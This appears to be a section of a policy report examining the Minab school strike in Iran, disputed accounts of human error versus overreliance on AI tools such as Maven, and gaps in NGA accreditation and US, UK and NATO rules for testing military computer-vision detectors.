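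The school stood next to a complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, described how such a site ends up in a strike plan. Its sources were former military officials and people who knew about parts of the bombing campaign. The complex was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades and Central Command maintained. Military lawyers examine such lists and would have removed the building if it had been listed as a school.

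Albergotti writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*, a Croatian news report, adds that the wall between the school and the base had stood for years, but the images used for targeting were too old to show it. Public sources also placed a school at the site, including Iranian business listings that Reuters found.

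### Why nobody noticed the change

A building's position stays the same for decades, so an old record can look reliable when the building's use has changed. Suppose that buildings on a target list change use at a steady rate *h* per year. The probability that a record is still correct after *t* years is then

P(still correct) = e^(−*ht*)

If *h* is 1 per cent, a record that began as certain has a 0.99 probability of still being correct after one year, which is the threshold in the earlier strike example, and about 0.90 after ten. Of 1,000 ten-year-old records, about 95 would be wrong. The real rate is unknown and surely differs between a missile silo and an office block, but a date on each record would at least show which to recheck first.

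According to Albergotti's sources, people would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, common practice was to request a computer-vision review that compares images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested one at Minab.

On this description, the order of the steps was a weakness, because software that could find changes people overlook ran only if a person had already noticed something odd. A reviewer who saw one image of a walled building next to a military base, with no older image for comparison, would have had little reason to use it.

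Running the comparison on every fixed target first would have taken little work. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets and 400 show some visible change since their last review. At ten minutes per target, checking those 400 takes about 67 hours, or just under seven hours each for ten analysts. The software would flag many harmless changes, such as new roofs and car parks, and an analyst would still have to work out that a new wall and entrance might mean a new user. The analyst could then have searched business listings and found the site listed as a school.

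### Human error or overreliance on AI

Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target list. They say the staff failed to recognise subtle changes in the images and either missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. He adds that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this target was fixed and already on a list.

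Bloomberg's later reporting, carried by The Straits Times, is less favourable to AI. Pentagon investigators reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI all contributed. One advantage of this account is that the investigators interviewed people involved, while Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike and were partly describing how the process normally works. But Bloomberg also relied on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government can check what the investigators meant by "overreliance".

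The two accounts are compatible if people left an error in the database and others then trusted software to find it. "Overreliance" could mean that staff treated a target's appearance in the system as proof that somebody had checked it, in which case the system should show who last verified a target and when. It could also mean that they expected Maven to detect outdated records, in which case they need to know which checks the software performs. Or they may have skipped a check because the software had made the rest of the process so fast, and only in that case would more time for review solve the problem. The experiments on automation bias make each error plausible, but they can't establish which one happened at Minab.

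Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is also untested. Whether AI could have prevented it depends on the tool and how the military used it. A building detector would have raised no alarm, but a change-detection model might have flagged the wall. A language model might have found the business listing if someone had used it to search for the address.

Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If that is right, it may well have supported the Minab strike, but "supported" could cover anything from displaying a map to proposing the target. According to TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a person had verified it.

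### The language model and Palantir's reply

Democracy Now! reported in mid-March that the Maven Smart System included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, although Trump had ordered federal agencies in late February to stop using Anthropic's products. It also reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether the AI system had played a role in the strike. None of this shows that Claude processed the record of the school, and there is no public evidence that it selected the target.

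In an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, Manson described the system as a digital map that receives more than 160 intelligence feeds. Having many feeds can help analysts catch an error if somebody compares them. If a language model summarises a target file without checking the other feeds, it can repeat an outdated description in a new, well-written paragraph, and a reader may then mistake the summary's date for the date of the information.

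Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that AI tools sift data in seconds but humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement doesn't resolve the question about Minab, because a person can approve a target without any way to see that the information about it is old.

Palantir has defended Maven in general terms. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, and that it left the US military better prepared to win wars responsibly and precisely. The reply, quoted in Bot Mutiny, contains no accuracy figures or discussion of either strike.

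### The unreleased reports

In March, the Pentagon opened an investigation of the Minab strike and interviewed service members who had taken part. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth on 8 October about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school.

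A week later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official replied that it was still under way and that there was nothing to announce. The report does not seem to have been made public since then.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, because the 30-day limit would have little effect if the Pentagon could postpone completion, and descriptions of the investigation as both "all but complete" and "ongoing" suggest it could. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations.

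Staff cuts may have weakened both the checks before strikes and the reviews afterwards. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Hegseth cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. A resolution to impeach him, introduced by the Republican congressman Thomas Massie, links such cuts to the bombing of the school. The cuts came before the strike, according to the resolution, but this does not prove a larger staff would have caught the error.

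### What better scores and records could have exposed

Better calibration would probably not have prevented either strike. At Barisha the detected object was a vehicle, so a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 for "vehicle" would have been right, but it would not have shown whether the men inside were hostile. No public account of Minab includes a detection score. Calibration could have mattered there only if staff relied on a model's score to judge whether the site was military or had changed, and the Pentagon hasn't disclosed whether they did.

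Source records could have exposed more:

| Failure | What a record could have shown | When it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Barisha: no evidence of who was in the van | That the system had detected a vehicle and knew nothing about its occupants | Before the strike, if the commander had time to read it |
| Barisha: a warning two or three seconds before the strike | When Maven first detected the van, and so how much earlier a warning was possible | Only in the review afterwards |
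| Minab: outdated information about the building | The date of the last image and of the last check on the building's use | Days or years before the strike |
| Minab: reported overreliance on AI | Which checks the software had run and which person had confirmed them | Before the strike, and in the investigation |

The case for records is much stronger at Minab than at Barisha, because the target was fixed and there had been years to check it. A rule blocking a strike until someone has compared a recent image with the one on file would be better still, because a warning about an old date is easy to ignore. At Barisha the commander had perhaps a minute. A note reading "vehicle, occupants unknown" might have led to an earlier warning, but a soldier who already saw the van as a threat could have disregarded it.

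Keeping records also doesn't correct a wrong conclusion in them. To calibrate its judgements about who is hostile, the military has to learn which past judgements were wrong. Unless the second review of the Barisha strike changed the finding, the Pentagon's files still list the three men as enemy fighters, and a calibration test based on those files would count the strike as a correct identification.

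## Who sets the requirements and how models are accredited

After Minab, members of Congress asked whether a person had verified what an AI system found. No public American rule seems to set a minimum accuracy figure that such a system must meet before use. NGA's detectors are subject to the agency's own accreditation scheme and to the rules of the intelligence community and the Defense Department.

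### What NGA's accreditation covers

Whitworth announced the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) as a pilot in August 2024. Accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", according to NGA (2024). A developer who tested a model on near-copies of its training images should therefore fail, even if the model scored well. But a sound test can show that a model performs poorly, so the scheme also needs a minimum score, and NGA has not published one.

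Whitworth said that NGA would evaluate models by their level of maturity and that it was "addressing just the quality of the model", not autonomy (Federal News Network, 2024). NGA can reasonably ask less of an experimental model than of one in daily use, but users then need to know the level at which a model passed.

He tied the pilot to positive identification. He said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* that a wrong identification might lead to an apology on behalf of the nation or an alliance. The pilot covers both generative AI and ordinary computer vision. The two need different tests, because counting correct bounding boxes doesn't measure whether a written reason for a detection is faithful.

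NGA's public descriptions of AGAIM mention neither calibration nor explanation. In them, NGA does promise risk management and greater trustworthiness, and either could involve a calibration test. But a supplier cannot tell from them whether NGA measures D-ECE, at which threshold, or on how many detections.

Some of this may be in the "NGA model card". The agency had developed criteria for the card by May 2025, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). A model card is a short document that typically describes a model's intended use, training data and test results. If analysts received the card with each detection, it could supply much of the source information that Directive 203 expects of them. NGA has not published the criteria or a completed card.

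AGAIM covers models, but analysts and commanders use whole systems. In June 2025, NGA ran NGA Maven, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office ran the Maven Smart System. CSIS notes that oversight of the two had already moved several times. An accredited model can therefore send its bounding boxes to a platform that another office controls, where someone may choose a different operating threshold or turn a score into a green box. Somebody has to test the model again in that setting.

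### From two models to a 90-day campaign

In the same May 2025 speech, almost nine months after the launch, Whitworth announced the first two accreditations. NGA Maven used one of the models, and a partner in the intelligence community had developed the other. Whitworth gave no test results and did not say how many models Maven runs, so the share of its models that are accredited is unknown.

Whitworth also issued an "open invitation" to other organisations to seek accreditation, including the military services, the combatant commands, industry, universities and international partners. This suggests that accreditation was voluntary for them. He hoped that the pilot would become a "pathfinder" for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024).

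By May 2026, NGA was inviting companies to a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", a 90-day process described in SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Companies with accredited models could have an advantage in bidding for contracts. The article doesn't name AGAIM, but the campaign looks like a larger continuation of it.

Accreditation was still active in mid-2026. Camden (2026), in *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*, connected NGA's July request for industry input with its efforts to develop its accreditation tools further. The request is on a classified website, and companies need a top-secret clearance to respond. The public can't see how many models have passed or failed.

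Although 90 days is short for a government approval, it is a long time to wait for a retrained detector during a war. If Maven's developers had retrained a model on 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a 90-day approval process would have ended on 25 May. The models' performance had largely recovered by then without such a process.

Models built in the field leave even less time for accreditation. NGA's GAMBLER system lets troops create a detector for a particular need in hours or days instead of months, Whitworth said, and sends its detections to handheld devices used by everyone from the brigade commander to platoon members. NGA can't put each of these models through a 90-day review, but it could accredit the procedure for building them and require every new model to pass a short automated test on local images before its detections reach a platoon.

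### Training people to use the models

NGA also set up a course, GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), and held pilot classes in April and May 2024. The course has versions for developers and users, and participants sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. The agency planned to eventually open it to anyone coding or using GEOINT AI in the wider community.

Two years later, it was unclear how far this had gone. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) still described GREAT on its website as a programme it was establishing, although the page may have been out of date. Rear Admiral Baker said in June 2026 that existing NGA staff must complete AI and data-management training and that new hires must show such skills (Edwards, 2026, *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*). He did not say whether GREAT was the required course.

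Training may well help, and the finding that the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often is consistent with that. But a signed pledge doesn't show that an analyst can spot a false launcher. NGA could find out whether the training works by giving graduates and untrained colleagues the same hidden test cases.

### Who checks the detections that NGA buys

The Luno purchasing programme has two parts. Luno A is a five-year, $290 million arrangement for unclassified computer vision and analytic services, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*. Luno B is worth up to $200 million, and 13 companies won places on it in January 2025. One was Maxar's intelligence business, since renamed Vantor, which later won an order to detect changes in the Earth's surface from optical and radar images.

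Taylor reported that Maxar used a partner, Enabled Intelligence, for "model validation" on its earlier object-detection order. A check by a second company is better than none, but Maxar announced the partner as part of its own team, so this is not the same as a test by the buyer. The announcement gave no pass mark and did not specify whether Enabled Intelligence would validate the model once or check each delivery of detections.

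NGA can test a company's product itself before it has a formal requirement, using no-cost agreements called "bailments". Whitworth said NGA had made 53 since 2018, more than a dozen had led to a contract or research agreement, and setting one up can take two weeks. NGA could use a bailment to run a detector on images the company has never seen, then repeat the test on deliveries after signing a contract.

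Accreditation can't replace those later tests. A company may pass with images from one satellite and then add another to meet a delivery deadline. Maxar planned to combine its own satellite images with those of a partner, Satellogic, so a buyer would need separate results for each sensor.

### Products made wholly by machine

Checks are most needed when no analyst handles the product. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software writes even the "machine-generated GEOINT" label, using information included with the product. If that information lists a person who only opened the file, the label could wrongly suggest that a person interpreted the image.

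Whitworth wanted readers to understand the "risk continuum" they were operating under. The label would help them more if it included a measured accuracy rate, such as "180 of 200 similar detections were correct in tests on this sensor".

NGA has not publicly explained how it decides which AI products need human review. In May 2025, Whitworth acknowledged that threats foreseen with AI need some corroboration before anyone briefs a combatant commander or the president (Executive Gov, 2025). Two weeks later, he described products that were made without human involvement and that the most senior readers might see. These statements are compatible if NGA releases low-risk products automatically and holds warnings for review, or if software does the corroborating.

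The label was in use in 2025, and Edwards still listed it among NGA's AI measures in June 2026. NGA has released no figures on how many such products it issues or later corrects. Its broader AI plan might provide some rules. According to Developments Today's *The NGA is preparing a formal roadmap for artificial intelligence*, the agency's director, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, said in May that this "blueprint" was nearly finished and would cover AI governance. It was still forthcoming in mid-June, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*.

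### The wider American rules

Intelligence Community Directive 505 covers AI governance across the intelligence agencies. Dividing up responsibility for AI is useful, but it doesn't replace a test requirement for a particular detector.

The White House's October 2024 framework for AI in national security goes further by prohibiting agencies from issuing intelligence based solely on AI output without "sufficient warnings" to the reader, which closely matches the purpose of NGA's label. It also prohibits using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without "rigorous testing and assurance" and oversight by trained staff, but doesn't define how much testing is rigorous. The framework's force has been uncertain since January 2025, when President Trump ordered a review of policies made under his predecessor's AI order.

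Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". The requirement for understandable controls is weaker than a requirement to explain each detection, because an operator can understand how to switch a system off without knowing why it marked a lorry as a launcher.

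The directive applies to weapons, not to detections in intelligence reports, but the same model could be used for both. One of NGA's stated aims is to deliver computer-vision models to the military services "for use on autonomous systems". If a service installs such a model in a weapon, the directive applies to the weapon. If the same model fills a target list that a person approves, the directive may not apply, even though a false detection could kill the same people.

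The department's ethical principles of 2020 cover both uses. They require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The Pentagon's testing guidance, issued in late 2024 and early 2025, describes how programmes should test AI but leaves the pass marks to each programme's requirements, which for a detector are often classified.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It creates a board that can waive internal requirements that slow AI projects. These requirements could include the department's own testing rules. NGA intends its blueprint to align with this strategy.

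The Pentagon also has fewer people to do independent checks. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier government staff. The reported cuts to civilian-protection teams also reduced checks after strikes. Staff numbers don't measure the quality of testing, but a smaller office can examine fewer detectors, and developers keep retraining them.

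Congress may add requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models under a common framework, which could eventually define standard measures. The House and Senate proposals that followed Minab concern the release of investigations after a strike, so they would not set an error rate for a model before a strike.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is binding within the ministry and puts five earlier ethical principles into practice. One requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Another requires that relevant people "appropriately" understand the systems and their outputs, and that designers include ways to achieve this.

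The word "demonstrably" usefully puts the burden of proof on the project. The British rule is more direct about understanding outputs than the American directive on weapons, but it leaves each project to decide what counts as a demonstration.

| Rule | What it covers | Words on reliability or understanding | Common numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIM | GEOINT models submitted for accreditation | "methodology and robustness" | None published |
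| October 2024 framework | AI in US national security | "rigorous testing and assurance" | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapons with autonomous functions | "readily understandable to trained operators" | None |
| JSP 936 | AI in UK defence | "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | None |

The European Union's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

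Differing national rules also complicate sharing. A NATO official said in May 2026 that the alliance needs policies for sharing AI-generated intelligence (Wentling 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). The 32 members currently share even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. An ally that receives a detection scored 0.92 without the model's test results can't tell whether the model would meet the ally's own standard.

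### What a testable requirement would contain

Whitworth has called positive identification a "no-fail mission". This is an understandable ambition, but no finite test can show that a detector never fails, so a requirement needs a tolerable error rate and a method for measuring it. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers for a detector that proposes missile launchers for an analyst to review.

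| Item | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Class, sensor and region | Wheeled missile launchers, in complete scenes from one named satellite sensor and one named region, in summer and winter |
| Precision at the operating threshold | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 0.85 |
| Recall at the same threshold | Lower end of the interval at least 0.75, from a separate search by people who have not seen the boxes |
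| Calibration error in the top score band | For boxes scored 0.90 or more, mean score within 0.05 of the share correct, on at least 200 boxes |
| Referral rate | At most 10% of detections need a second analyst |
| Source record | Image time, sensor, viewing angle, model version, threshold and test results, attached to every detection |
| Retest trigger | A new sensor, region or model version, or fewer than 80 correct boxes in a monthly sample of 100 |

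The interval prevents a lucky result on a small test from counting as proof. If 45 of 50 detections are correct, precision is 0.90, but the interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96, so the detector fails. If 180 of 200 are correct, precision is still 0.90, but the interval narrows to about 0.85 to 0.93, so the detector just passes.

The Air Force model that Simpson described would have failed the calibration limit if someone had tested it on the second sensor, because its apparent gap of 0.65 was 13 times the limit.

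The monthly sample of 100 reliably detects only large declines in precision. A detector whose precision stayed at 0.90 would trigger a retest by chance less than once in 1,000 months, while one whose precision had fallen to 0.70 would trigger a retest in about 98 per cent of months. The sample would usually miss a smaller decline, such as a fall to 0.85.

The table has no row for heat maps. A buyer who wants explanations could instead limit how much recall may fall when the developer moves launchers onto new backgrounds. The limits should also depend on the use. For example, a first search of a large region can tolerate far lower precision.

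### Do such requirements cost too much time?

Commanders can reasonably object that a detector that fails the test may still be better than tired analysts working alone, and that an army under attack can't wait for a perfect sample. The interval requirement makes the problem worse, because a detector with a true precision of 0.90 would fail the illustrative test by chance about 44 per cent of the time on 200 detections.

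A larger test mostly solves that problem. On 1,000 detections, the same detector would almost always pass. Checking them at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or roughly one long working day for 20 analysts. The recall test takes longer because people have to search whole scenes, and collecting images of enough real launchers may take longer still. Developers also need those images for retraining, so much of the work would be necessary anyway.

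A command can also use a detector for a limited purpose before it passes testing. Analysts could use an untested model to help choose which images to open first, provided that its boxes are marked "not tested on this sensor" and nobody copies them straight onto a target list. In Ukraine, analysts could have used the weakened models this way in the first weeks while others labelled new images.

The time saved by skipping tests also has to be weighed against the resulting errors. Whitworth said Army leaders want units to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At a precision of 0.85, a thousand proposed targets would include 150 false ones. Even 20 people sharing the work would have only 72 seconds for each decision. Delay may sometimes be the greater risk, as the January 2026 strategy says, but a commander can't know when without an estimate of the error rate.

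Suppliers may also learn to pass the test without improving the detector. A detector with a true precision of 0.85 has about a 3 per cent chance of passing a single test with 200 detections. If a company submits 20 versions with that precision, each tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. NGA should therefore limit the number of attempts, keep the test images secret and record failures as well as passes.

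It is reasonable to keep the results secret too, since an adversary who knew that a detector fails in snow could exploit that weakness. But NGA could classify the scores and still publish which measures it uses, the smallest sample it accepts and how many models have passed and failed.
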